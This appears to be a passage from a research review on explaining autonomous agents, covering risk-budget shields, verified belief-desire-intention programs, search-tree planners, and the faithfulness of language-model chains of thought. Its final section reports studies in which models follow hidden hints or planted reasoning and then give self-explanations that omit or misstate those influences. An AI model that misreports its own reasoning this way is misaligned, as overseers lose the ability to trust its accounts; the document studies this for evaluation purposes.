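One solution, used in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), is to give the agent a risk budget for the whole run. In the example, the vehicle starts with a budget of 0.2. If it overtakes at the first chance, the possible collision uses up 0.1 of that, and the other 0.1 has to cover the 90% of cases where it survives. Its new budget is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. Overtaking again would need 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the vehicle had stayed behind the first time, it would still have 0.2 and could overtake now.

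The vehicle's position and surroundings are identical in both cases, so a tree that tests only these features can't explain why the shield blocks the action in one and allows it in the other. A correct explanation must mention the earlier overtaking, for instance by including the remaining budget as a feature. Rieder and colleagues' trees work because their shields' decisions don't depend on past events.

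Heck and colleagues also prove that a shield whose decisions depend only on what has happened so far can't both keep the total risk within a limit and avoid interfering with any acceptable policy. Suppose a vehicle arrives at junction A or junction B with equal chance, and driving on without stopping always causes a collision. With an intentionally unrealistic risk limit of 0.5, a policy that stops at only one junction is acceptable. At junction A, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done at B. If it lets the vehicle drive on at both junctions, it allows a policy that stops at neither, which has a risk of 1. If it blocks driving on at either junction, it interferes with an acceptable policy that stops only at the other.

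Hamel-De le Court and colleagues nevertheless prove that their shield permits every safe policy. The two results are compatible because their agent must divide its budget among the possible next states before it learns which will occur. The agent commits to stopping at B when it gives its whole budget to junction A.

A short horizon can also hide risk. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent that chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, and the other is more rewarding but dangerous. With shield horizons of up to 75 steps, the agent took the dangerous road and violated the specification in 40.1% of runs, the same rate as without a shield. With a horizon of 100 steps, the rate was zero. An explanation of the first choice based on the shorter horizons would not have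 revealed the danger. Rieder and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by using an unlimited horizon.

### When the environment model is wrong

The main objection to shields is that their guarantee depends on how good the environment model is. Supporters of shields accept this. Jansen and colleagues write that the validity of the results depends only on the quality of the model. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call it generally unrealistic to assume a suitable model is available.

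In the largest highway task, Rieder and colleagues saw a small number of crashes while training with a shield that was supposed to allow no risk. They attribute the crashes to inaccuracies in the model. Such inaccuracies also affect the explanations, because the execution tree takes its futures from the model. If brakes always grip in the model, the execution tree will never show a skid, and the category tree may classify a state as safe shortly before a crash, even though both trees describe the shield exactly.

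Developers can respond by making the model pessimistic. A conservative abstraction merges similar states and assumes the worst for the whole group. For example, if braking fails with probability 0.15 at 5 metres and 0.05 at 10 metres, the model can treat all distances from 5 to 10 metres as "near" and use 0.15. The shield will then block some harmless actions at 10 metres, but it won't underestimate the danger at 5. Simplifying a model doesn't always make it conservative. Jansen and colleagues divide the area around other road users or robots into zones, such as near and far, and assume that each road user or robot behaves the same way throughout a zone. If that assumption is false, the computed risk can be too low.

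Another response is to learn the model from data and keep track of the possible error. Suppose a vehicle skidded in 10 of 200 recorded attempts to brake on a wet road, and every skid causes a collision. The estimated risk is 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.1. Galesloot and colleagues calculate a margin around such estimates with a standard formula,

√(ln(2/δ) / (2N)),

where N is the number of observations and δ is the accepted probability that the true value lies outside the margin. With δ = 0.05 and N = 200, the margin is about 0.096, so the risk could be as high as 0.146 and a cautious shield blocks the action. With 2,000 observations and the same share of skids, the margin shrinks to 0.03 and the upper limit to 0.08, so the shield allows it. The margins in a real shield are wider, because the guarantee has to hold for all the probabilities in the model at once.

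Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared cautious shields of this kind with shields that treated the estimates as exact. They collected from 10 to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action, and set the overall confidence to 95%. The cautious shields met the required safety level in every test where they could be built, while the others often missed it when the number of samples was small or moderate. With very little data, the margins were sometimes so wide that no cautious shield could meet the requirement. The researchers measured safety over only 15 episodes per evaluation. Even if none of them contains a violation, that is still compatible with a true risk of about 18%, so the proof is better evidence for the guarantee than the experiments are.

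The proof still rests on assumptions that data can't fully confirm. If an event never occurs in 20,000 samples, it may be impossible or very rare. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that they know which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a certain probability. Galesloot and colleagues assume that the possible transitions and the unsafe states are known. Brorholt and colleagues also assume that the environment doesn't change, so measurements from summer roads would give no guarantee on ice.

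In a task about avoiding another aircraft, Brorholt and colleagues found that some cautious shields led to less safe policies than optimistic ones, which assume the lowest risk compatible with the data. The agent found a mediocre route early and gathered data mainly there. This narrowed the error margins for that route, so it looked safer than unexplored alternatives, and the shield kept the agent on it.

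When a shield relies on a learned model, an explanation of why it blocked an action should give the whole interval of possible risk. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk is somewhere between 10% and 30%, with a limit of 20%. A cautious shield blocks it, just as it would block an action with a known risk of 30%. An operator should collect more data in the first case and avoid the action in the second, but can't tell which case applies if the explanation is only "too risky". During training, the agent can't find out that a blocked action is harmless without trying it, so Brorholt and colleagues let it choose a random action 5% of the time, including actions that the shield forbids.

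## Agents that decide from stated beliefs, goals and plans

When a shield allows several actions, the reasons for choosing one of them are still hidden in the agent's network. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a programmer writes the possible reasons into the program in advance. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has committed to for reaching them. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces the terms to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. In the program, however, beliefs and goals are simply entries in lists.

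### Three plans for the vehicle

A plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is the event that brings the plan into consideration, usually a new goal or belief. The guard gives conditions on the agent's beliefs, and the body lists the steps to carry out. A very small program for the vehicle could consist of three plans:

| Plan | Trigger | Guard | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New goal "travel" | "near" is among the beliefs | Brake |
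| 2 | New goal "travel" | Neither "near" nor "lights on" is among the beliefs | Accelerate |
| 3 | New goal "travel" | None | Keep the speed |

The agent repeats a fixed cycle:

1. Update the beliefs from the sensors.
2. Take an event, such as a new goal, and find the plans whose trigger matches it.
3. Keep only the plans whose guard follows from the current beliefs. Researchers call these plans applicable.
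4. Adopt one applicable plan as an intention. This agent takes the first one in the list.
5. Carry out the plan's steps.

Suppose an object is 12 metres ahead, the brake lights in front are off and the road is wet. The program turns any distance below 20 metres into the belief "near". The goal "travel" matches the triggers of all three plans. The guard of plan 1 holds, the guard of plan 2 fails because of "near", and plan 3 has no guard. Plans 1 and 3 are therefore applicable, and the vehicle brakes because plan 1 comes first.

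If the program logs its beliefs and the plans it considered, the answers to a passenger's questions can come straight from the log:

- Why did it brake? It had the goal of travelling and believed that an object was near.
- Why didn't it accelerate? The plan for accelerating requires that "near" is not among the beliefs, and it was.
- Why didn't it keep its speed? That plan was applicable too, but the plan for braking comes earlier in the list.

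These explanations are built in, since the log contains the same entries that the program used to choose. They can also rule out influences, such as the wet road, which can't have affected the choice of plan because no plan mentions it. ILASP's rules also left out the road, but that showed only that the rules could fit the recording without it.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives exact rules for extracting such answers from larger programs, and shows how long they can get. In his example, an agent can get coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the agent starts by fetching its own. The full answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" has six parts:

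- the goal of getting kitchen coffee
- the beliefs that a staff card is available, that the agent has its own, and that the colleague, Ann, is not in her office
- preferences for its own card over a colleague's, and for kitchen coffee over shop coffee

If the question is "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", the answer shrinks to the agent having its own card and preferring to use it. Winikoff's method drops whatever both options have in common. Either card would have served the goal of getting kitchen coffee, so that goal can't explain the choice between them.

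The preferences are the weakest part of these answers. The method infers a preference whenever the agent passed over an applicable plan, so "it preferred braking" may only restate that it braked. In the vehicle's program, the preference is just the order of a list, and the designer's reason for that order isn't recorded. Winikoff notes that a programmer can add information about what each option is good for, which makes it possible to explain why one was better.

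### Proving that a car accelerates only when it believes it is safe

A log explains decisions that the agent has already made. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) instead checked every decision a BDI program could make. They wrote their agents in GWENDOLEN, a BDI programming language, and checked them with the model checker AJPF. Most model checkers need a separate model of the program, which may contain mistakes, but AJPF runs the program itself and explores all its possible executions.

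One of their programs is an adaptive cruise control that tries to drive at the speed limit. Four beliefs can reach it from outside: that the distance to the car in front is safe, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is pressing the accelerator, and that the driver is braking. Each can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. AJPF considers all of them, even those in which the driver accelerates and brakes at once. The researchers proved the property

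□(A accelerate → B safe),

where □ means "always", A means that the agent has just performed the action, and B means that the statement is among its beliefs. In words, whenever the car accelerates, it believes that its distance is safe.

The result isn't obvious from the program's purpose, because both the goal of reaching the speed limit and the driver pressing the accelerator can make the car speed up. Loos and colleagues had already proved that cars that obey a certain distance rule don't collide. The new proof shows that the goal and the driver's commands never lead the program to break that rule, as long as the belief "safe" is correct.

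### Why the proof stops at the agent's beliefs

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong if the belief is false. Two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The one behind may take a second to react, can accelerate at 2 m/s², and will brake at 5 m/s² or more. In the worst case, it accelerates for the whole second, travelling 21 metres and reaching 22 metres per second. It then needs another 22² / (2 × 5) = 48.4 metres to stop. The car in front can brake at up to 8 m/s², so it can stop in as little as 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. A safe gap must therefore be larger than 21 + 48.4 − 25 = 44.4 metres.

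If the gap is 40 metres but a faulty sensor reports 50, the program acquires the belief "safe" and may accelerate. The car could then crash without violating the property AJPF proved.

Dennis and colleagues deliberately prove only that the agent never chooses something it believes to be bad, not that nothing bad ever happens. The program has a finite number of choices, but their effects in the world are usually infinite in number and hard to predict. A model of the whole world would also contain assumptions that users, and even the modelers, might overlook. Dennis and colleagues prefer to prove what they can about the program and state any assumptions about the world separately.

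In one example, a search-and-rescue robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried under rubble. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot actually finds the person, the researchers had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays in one place. Without the last assumption the proof fails, since the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time. A shield's assumptions about the world, by contrast, are much harder to find because they are spread across the probabilities in its environment model.

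The property also has to be worth proving, since a car that never accelerates would satisfy the one above. The belief also has to mean what its name suggests. In the three-plan program, the vehicle accelerates when "near" is missing from its beliefs, so a failed distance sensor has the same effect as an empty road. The cruise control is better designed because it accelerates only if it holds the belief "safe".

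### How many states and how long

The study gives figures for satellites that have to fly in formation, but not for the cruise control. Each satellite has three thrusters, and its program can switch a thruster to a second fuel line if the first line breaks. The states in the table combine the program's state with the progress of the property being checked.

| What the agent eventually believes | Failures considered | States | Time |
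|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 s |
| A satellite is holding its position | One thruster, always repairable | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| A satellite is holding its position, or a thruster is broken | Any of the three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| All satellites have changed from a square to a line | None | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The first three rows are about a single satellite, and the last is about the agent that leads the group. All of them depend on stated assumptions, for example that requesting a route always produces one.

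These numbers are far smaller than the state spaces that other model checkers handle, and Dennis and colleagues admit that AJPF is very slow. But model checking revealed cases that the satellite program couldn't deal with, even though the researchers had already tested it in simulation and on physical equipment. For example, news of a broken thruster could arrive after the satellite had already abandoned its maneuver, or a repaired thruster could break again. The researchers added plans for these cases.

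### Vehicles that join a convoy

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, applied the method to convoys in which a professional driver leads and the other vehicles follow automatically. To join, a vehicle sends the leader a request. The leader has another vehicle open a gap of about 17 metres, then sends its agreement. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane, the automatic speed control closes the distance, and the automatic steering takes over once the vehicle is less than 20 metres from the one in front.

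The researchers proved that a vehicle that never believes it has the leader's agreement never starts to change lane, and that one that never believes it is close enough never switches on the automatic steering. A vehicle that did nothing would satisfy both properties, so they also proved that the vehicle does start to change lane if it asks to join, eventually receives the agreement and isn't already in the right lane.

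Checking the program for one vehicle took around 12 hours. AJPF couldn't handle several vehicles together or check deadlines, so Kamali and colleagues built a simplified model of a leader and three other vehicles by hand and gave it to Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. Uppaal took less than three seconds to verify properties such as a joining time of between 50 and 90 seconds.

The AJPF proofs apply to the agent itself, because AJPF checked the code that controls both the simulated vehicles and the real vehicle under development. Uppaal checked a simplified model, so its proofs may not hold for the agent, just as a proof about a surrogate tree may not hold for the original system. The researchers reduced this problem by describing the simplified model's behavior in temporal logic and verifying that the real code behaves the same way, apart from timing.

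The most serious gap is that the verified program has no procedures for keeping the convoy safe when messages arrive late, or for breaking it up when the delays can't be fixed. The researchers had to leave these procedures out because AJPF could no longer verify anything once they were added. A follow-up study, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018), adds reasoning about the stretch of road each vehicle needs, but still describes AJPF as resource-heavy.

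### Planners that search ahead

Some agents have no stored plans and work out what to do by simulating possible futures. A common method is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of states and actions from an environment model. *Unveiling Interesting Insights* (2025) describes its four stages, which the planner repeats many times:

1. Selection: follow promising actions from the present state to the edge of the tree.
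2. Expansion: add a new state there.
3. Simulation: play on from the new state with a simple default policy until the end.
4. Backpropagation: use the result to update the value estimates of all the states and actions on the way.

In the selection stage, the planner often chooses the action with the highest score

Q(s, a) + C √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the average result of action a so far, N(s) is the number of simulations that passed through state s, and N(s, a) is the number that took action a there. C determines how much the planner favors actions it has rarely tried. Suppose C is 1 and the vehicle has simulated braking 80 times with an average of 0.8, and keeping its speed 20 times with an average of 0.5. The scores are 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04 and 0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the next simulation starts with braking.

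The finished tree records everything the planner considered, but thousands of averages and counts aren't an explanation. An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, developed a way to question it. Their planner assigns passengers to vehicles in a transport service, and the people asking are dispatchers, who may know nothing about search algorithms. The dispatchers fill in the blanks in three kinds of question:

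- Factual: "Is it expected that [passenger 1] will be [dropped off] [late]?"
- Contrastive: "Why wasn't [passenger 1] assigned to [the red vehicle]?"
- Exploratory: "Can you tell me more about assigning [passenger 1] to [the green vehicle]?"

The program translates each question into computation tree logic, a temporal logic for futures that branch. The factual question becomes

AG(estimated time ≤ requested time + allowed delay),

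where A means "in every branch" and G means "at every future moment". The program checks the formula at each state in the tree, records by how many minutes any state violates it, and puts the results into a prepared text. In their example, the answer is that the planner simulated about 150 futures, that the vehicle misses the requested time in about 10% of cases, that the expected delay is 19 to 27 minutes, and that the main cause is about four other stops on the way.

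For a contrastive question, the program first checks whether the dispatcher's alternative breaks a fixed rule, such as the seat limit, and then whether it is less efficient. For an exploratory question, the program continues the search from the option the dispatcher asked about before it answers, because the planner runs few simulations of options that look poor at first.

The numbers matter more than whether the formula is true. AG is false if a single branch is late, whether or not the other 149 are. The paper also translates the question about lateness into two formulas, one requiring every branch to be late and the other requiring every branch to be on time. If 10% of the branches are late, both formulas are false, so a dispatcher who saw only that result could get opposite impressions from the two formulas.

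### True statements about the tree

The program's answers can be correct about the tree and still leave out how the planner arrived at its values. The simulation stage usually uses a random policy. Suppose that keeping its speed would have a value of 0.9 if the vehicle then drove sensibly, but the random policy crashes so often in the simulations that the average is only 0.4. Braking averages 0.6. The explanation "it braked because braking had a value of 0.6 and keeping the speed only 0.4" accurately describes the last step of the decision, but it leaves out that the lower value came from simulating random driving. More simulations reduce this effect, because the tree then covers more of the future and relies less on the random policy, but a planner on the road can't keep running them indefinitely.

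Some planners replace the random simulations with a neural network that estimates the value of a state. The tree then depends on estimates from an opaque model, and a logical check of the tree can't explain those estimates.

An and colleagues compute the percentage of late arrivals over the states in the search tree, where the planner visits promising branches more often than others. "About 10%" therefore describes the search, and the probability that a real passenger arrives late may be quite different. The simulated future requests come from a model of demand, which may also be wrong.

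Participants in an 82-person survey rated these explanations higher than a map or a drawing of the search tree, but such ratings measure only plausibility. Veronese and colleagues add that answers designed for users make it hard to measure the properties of a policy as a whole.

The fixed question forms limit what people can ask, and experts have to rewrite the formulas for each new task. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the logical check but uses a language model to translate freely worded questions. On 620 questions, this system scored 72% for factual consistency, compared with 42% for GPT-4o alone. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) removes the formulas and has a language model write the explanation from the search tree's statistics. In a test of 21 questions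 about an agent crossing a frozen lake, 15 of the explanations mentioned all the required evidence.

Requiring an explanation to mention the evidence doesn't ensure that it reports the evidence correctly, as the sample explanation in the same paper shows. According to the explanation, the agent went left because the alternatives were too risky. But it lists the risk of moving down as 34.1%, then a few lines later as 78.4%. The risk of going left was 58.4%, so if the first figure were right, moving down would have been less risky, contradicting the stated reason. A program that copies computed values into a template wouldn't make this kind of mistake.

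### Can hand-written plans keep up?

An obvious objection to BDI agents is that someone has to write all their plans and they don't improve with experience. Joining a convoy takes at least six plans, and the guard of one of them has eight conditions. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) identifies this manual work as a weakness of AgentSpeak, a well-known BDI language. It proposes generating the plans automatically from goals written in a logic that accounts for other agents' cooperation or competition. This would save labor, but a longer list of plans would make verification even slower.

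Researchers have also tried to combine BDI programs with machine learning. How much of a program's behavior can still be explained depends on which part is learned. If a neural network supplies the beliefs, people can still read the program's reasoning, but the network's mistakes are hidden, as they are when a SCoBot gets its objects from a neural network.

Learning which applicable plan to choose makes the agent's decisions less difficult to explain than other learning does. If every plan that accelerates a car requires the belief "safe", and the car acts before that belief can change, then it accelerates only when it believes it is safe, however it chooses among the plans. The plans' guards then block actions as a shield does. Like a shield, they explain why an action was unavailable, but not why the agent chose one applicable plan over another.

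A third possibility is to let a generative model write new plans. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a design in which generative models may propose beliefs and draft plans, while explicit rules determine what the agent adopts. A proposed goal becomes an intention only after it passes feasibility checks or a person approves it. Monitors check whether the plan's conditions still hold, and rules specify when the agent must reconsider. This seems the most promising of the hybrid designs, because the log can show which checks a plan passed and what made the agent drop it. However, the log can't explain why the model proposed that plan. A check can also give the wrong result if the beliefs it uses are wrong, and the same model may have supplied some of them.

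Dennis and colleagues suggest that an agent could verify a new plan against its safety constraints before using it. The check for the convoy took 12 hours, which would be far too slow for a vehicle that needs the plan while driving. Faster computers will help, but each belief a new plan adds increases the number of combinations to check.

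## Language-model agents that explain themselves in words

A BDI agent's log explains its choices because the program chose from the entries in that log, but a language-model agent keeps no such list of reasons. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, using the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. It becomes an agent when software carries out some of what it writes, such as a search query, a computer command or an instruction to brake. The same network can also write reasons in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to read than a tree or a formula.

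### Reasons written before and after an action

Suppose a language model drives the vehicle. It might write "The brake lights ahead are on and the gap is only 12 metres, so braking is best" before it gives the command to brake. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought, often thousands of tokens, in a thinking section separate from the visible answer. If a passenger asks afterwards why the vehicle braked, the model writes a new text, called a self-explanation.

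A chain of thought can affect the action, because the network processes it before writing the command. But the network also has access to the original input, so it can brake because of a wet road that the text never mentions. It can also write sentences that have no effect on the command. Training usually does little to prevent either problem. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues note in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) that prominent published methods for training reasoning models mainly reward correct answers and don't check whether the written steps are a valid way to reach them.

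A self-explanation written after the action can't have affected it. The network may still have access to some of the information that produced the action, but it could also write a convincing explanation the way a bystander would, by looking at the situation and finding a sensible reason to brake. So neither kind of text is a built-in explanation, even though the same network chose the action and wrote the text.

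### Hints that change the answer

One common intervention test adds a hint to a question. Suppose a model answers B, but switches to C when the question includes the remark that a professor favors C. The remark caused the switch, so a faithful account of the reasoning should mention it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that models often follow such hints without mentioning them. Chen et al. (2025) found the same in reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that the models acknowledged the influence of some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

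Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 responses, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the thinking section and the visible answer of each of these responses for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked". Only the thinking section contained such a word in 55.4% of them, both parts did in 32.4%, neither did in 11.8%, and only the visible answer did in 0.5%. A user who read only the visible answers would therefore have seen no word related to the hint in about two thirds of these responses.

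The share of responses with hint words only in the thinking section ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Where models mentioned the hint also depended on the kind of hint. Models that agreed with a professor mentioned the professor in both the thinking section and the answer 58.8% of the time, but when the hint was improperly obtained information, 62.7% of responses mentioned it only in the thinking section.

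Searching for words misses paraphrases and counts a sentence that rejects the professor's opinion as an acknowledgment. Young also counts every response that chose the suggested wrong answer as influenced, although the model might have made some of those mistakes without the hint. The study is good evidence that visible answers leave out much of what the thinking section contains, but weaker evidence about what caused the answers. Young states that it measures mentions of the hint, not faithfulness.

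### Sentences planted in the chain of thought

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed the hint in the model's own thinking section. They asked three open-weight models for lists that almost always included a particular item, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then started the thinking section with a sentence telling the model to leave that item out, and let the model continue. Some of these sentences gave a plausible reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others gave an extreme one, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why the item was missing.

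The table shows how often the lists still contained the item and how often the model's explanation gave the planted reason as the model's own. Each percentage is based on 100 attempts at each of 50 kinds of list.

| Model | Item listed, no hint | Item listed, extreme hint | Extreme reason disclosed | Item listed, plausible hint | Plausible reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
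| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The planted sentences clearly changed the lists, so a chain of thought can cause a model to change its answer. But the later explanations usually gave another reason, for example that the list was meant to cover a range of fields. A model's chain of thought may therefore influence its action even when its self-explanation misreports that influence.

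The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues say they asked the follow-up question when the item was missing, but they report 30,000 follow-ups, the total number of lists with a planted hint. If that includes lists that still contained the item, there was sometimes no influence to disclose. In the most favorable case, DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible hints would rise from 35.3% to 35.3 / 56.4, or about 63%. Its rate for extreme hints would rise to only about 7%, so the main finding would still hold.

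Hao and colleagues also report that patterns of internal activity associated with flattery and deception were strong while the models wrote the false explanations. They take this as a sign that the failures are systematic. This finding doesn't establish an intention to deceive, since training a model to give polite, acceptable answers could also lead it to leave out a remark about hating humans.

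### Has the network already settled on an answer?

Researchers can also edit the chain of thought after the model has written it. If the answer stays the same after a step is removed, it didn't depend on that step. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes into them. They found that models could often still reach the correct answer, which suggests that some of the text justified an answer the model would have given anyway.

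A more direct method is to look for the answer inside the network before it appears in the text. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, and a fixed calculation turns the last layer's list into probabilities for the next token. A technique called the logit lens applies the same calculation to earlier layers, which gives a rough estimate of the token the model will predict.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens on nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step of the chain of thought, they checked whether the internal probability of the correct answer exceeded 0.3 and whether that answer had already appeared in the text. Their alignment score is the share of steps where the two checks give the same result. If the vehicle's chain of thought has ten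 steps, for example, the internal probability of "brake" might be above 0.3 from step 3 onward, while braking is first mentioned in the text at step 8. Both checks fail at steps 1 and 2 and both pass at steps 8 to 10, so the score is 5/10 = 0.5.

The average alignment score was 0.619, but scores depended heavily on the task. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.914 on a set of explicit logic problems, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.044 on a set of planning problems. Models that did well on a task did not always have high alignment. For example, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 98.3% of the planning problems, but its alignment score was only 0.329.

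Li and colleagues then sorted the mismatches with five detectors, more than one of which can flag the same step. Of 168,302 detections, 58.0% were of steps where the internal probability barely changed. They interpret these as text that continues after the network has settled on its answer. But a probability that stays low also barely changes, and in only 15% of these cases had the answer settled two or more steps before the text stated it. The 58.0% is therefore a poor estimate of how much text comes after the decision. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has settled on a wrong answer looks undecided.

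Their interventions provide better evidence. Replacing the text of steps that triggered only this detector changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighboring or random steps reduced it more. Cutting the chain of thought at one of these steps left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. This difference may be partly due to position, since these steps could come later and leave more of the reasoning intact. The replacement test largely avoids this problem by comparing these steps with their neighbors. The tests suggest that much of this text makes no difference to the answer, but they don't show that long chains of thought are useless in general.

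### Steps that look important and steps that are

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text of a chain of thought reveals which step decided the answer. To measure a step's importance, they had the model finish 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, then took the difference in how often it reached its original final answer. Reinforcement learning researchers call this difference the advantage.

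In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that it might have made one in the coordinates of a point. The second sentence led the model to find a wrong sign and raised its chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42. The first didn't change that chance, although the two sentences look equally important.

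Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 0.1. In the chains of thought of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, only about 2% of steps in mathematics problems qualified. When they asked general-purpose language models to find these steps from the text, the best one got only one-ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. They then trained models specifically for this task, and the results suggest that decisive mistakes are much easier to recognize in the text than decisive insights. When the final answer was wrong, 55–60% of the steps these models ranked highest were consequential, close to the best possible result. When the final answer was right, only 8–16% were, although a perfect judge could have reached about 72%.

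The same method can be used with hints, where it gives more detail than a keyword search. Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B about 100 disputes in which a person had probably behaved badly. The share of its chains of thought with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without a hint to 15% with a hint that the person was not in the wrong. The hint had usually fixed the answer before the reasoning began, so even an honest mention of the hint would have had little effect on the answer.

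A step with no measured importance may still be logically necessary. If the vehicle's model would almost always compute the stopping distance anyway, interrupting it just before that calculation and letting it continue gives the same answer as interrupting it just after. The step's advantage is therefore zero, even though skipping the calculation entirely might change the action. Lanham and colleagues' deletions and Du and colleagues' repeated continuations therefore measure different things.

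### Correct answers with invalid steps

A chain of thought can also contain reasoning that doesn't support its conclusion. This is hard to check in ordinary prose, so Puduppully and colleagues used artificial school mathematics problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained a small model (124 million parameters) only on correct solutions to problems of up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer ones.

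At 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid solution. At 20 operations it was 7.5%, and at 23 it was 31.6%, or 750 of 2,376 correct answers. About half of these 750 solutions were well formed and had no arithmetic errors, so the mistake could be found only by comparing the solution with the problem. In one problem, for example, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and each salt marsh contains 21 manatees. A solution that adds the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to the count of a manatee's other organs still gets the right total.

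A reader who found such solutions reliable on familiar problems would therefore have been wrong to trust them on harder ones. The model had no incentive to hide anything and had never seen an invalid solution in training. But it was tiny compared with current language models, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating to those. They also emphasize that they measured the validity of solutions, not their faithfulness. An invalid solution could still faithfully record bad reasoning.

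In another experiment, they trained models on solutions with a scrambled beginning. With the first 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model solved 74.9% of problems with 15 operations, while a model trained to answer without writing any steps solved 24.7%. None of the scrambled solutions passed the check. Text can therefore help a model compute an answer without being a readable argument for it. Training on solutions copied from other problems didn't help. A model trained that way answered 81.7% of all familiar problems correctly, compared with 87.6% for the model without written steps.

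In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) propose a measure that compares the written argument with the earlier text the model relied on. For each step, they identify the earlier steps that logically support it. They then compare how well the model predicts the step from the question alone, from the question with the supporting steps, and from everything written so far. In a simplified version for a single step, suppose the model gives the step a probability of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 in these three cases. The supporting steps raise the probability by a factor of 4, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, and the rest of the text raises it by a factor of 2, which is 1 bit. One third of the model's dependence on earlier text therefore comes from text outside the logical argument for the step.

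Liu and colleagues found that answers with more of this hidden dependence were less certain across mathematical problems and questions that combine several facts. Hidden dependence was only weakly or inconsistently related to correctness, so high accuracy doesn't mean that the written argument reflects what the model relied on. The measure covers only dependence between steps, so it wouldn't detect a wet road that affected the action directly and never appeared in the text.

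### Predicting the model from its explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that people should not ignore what language models write about their own decisions, despite the failures found so far. They point out that tests with hints and reasoning errors only look for failures, and that such failures become rarer as models improve. They propose instead to measure how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's other decisions.

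In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's description, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains its judgment. Another language model, the predictor, sees the description and the judgment, then a second patient who differs in one or two features, such as age. It predicts the first model's judgment of the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues calculate how often each prediction is right and define the normalized simulatability gain as

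(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The denominator is the largest possible improvement. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised prediction accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%, so the gain is (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250), or 34.7%. This means the explanations removed slightly more than a third of the prediction errors. A gain of 100% would mean perfect predictions, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

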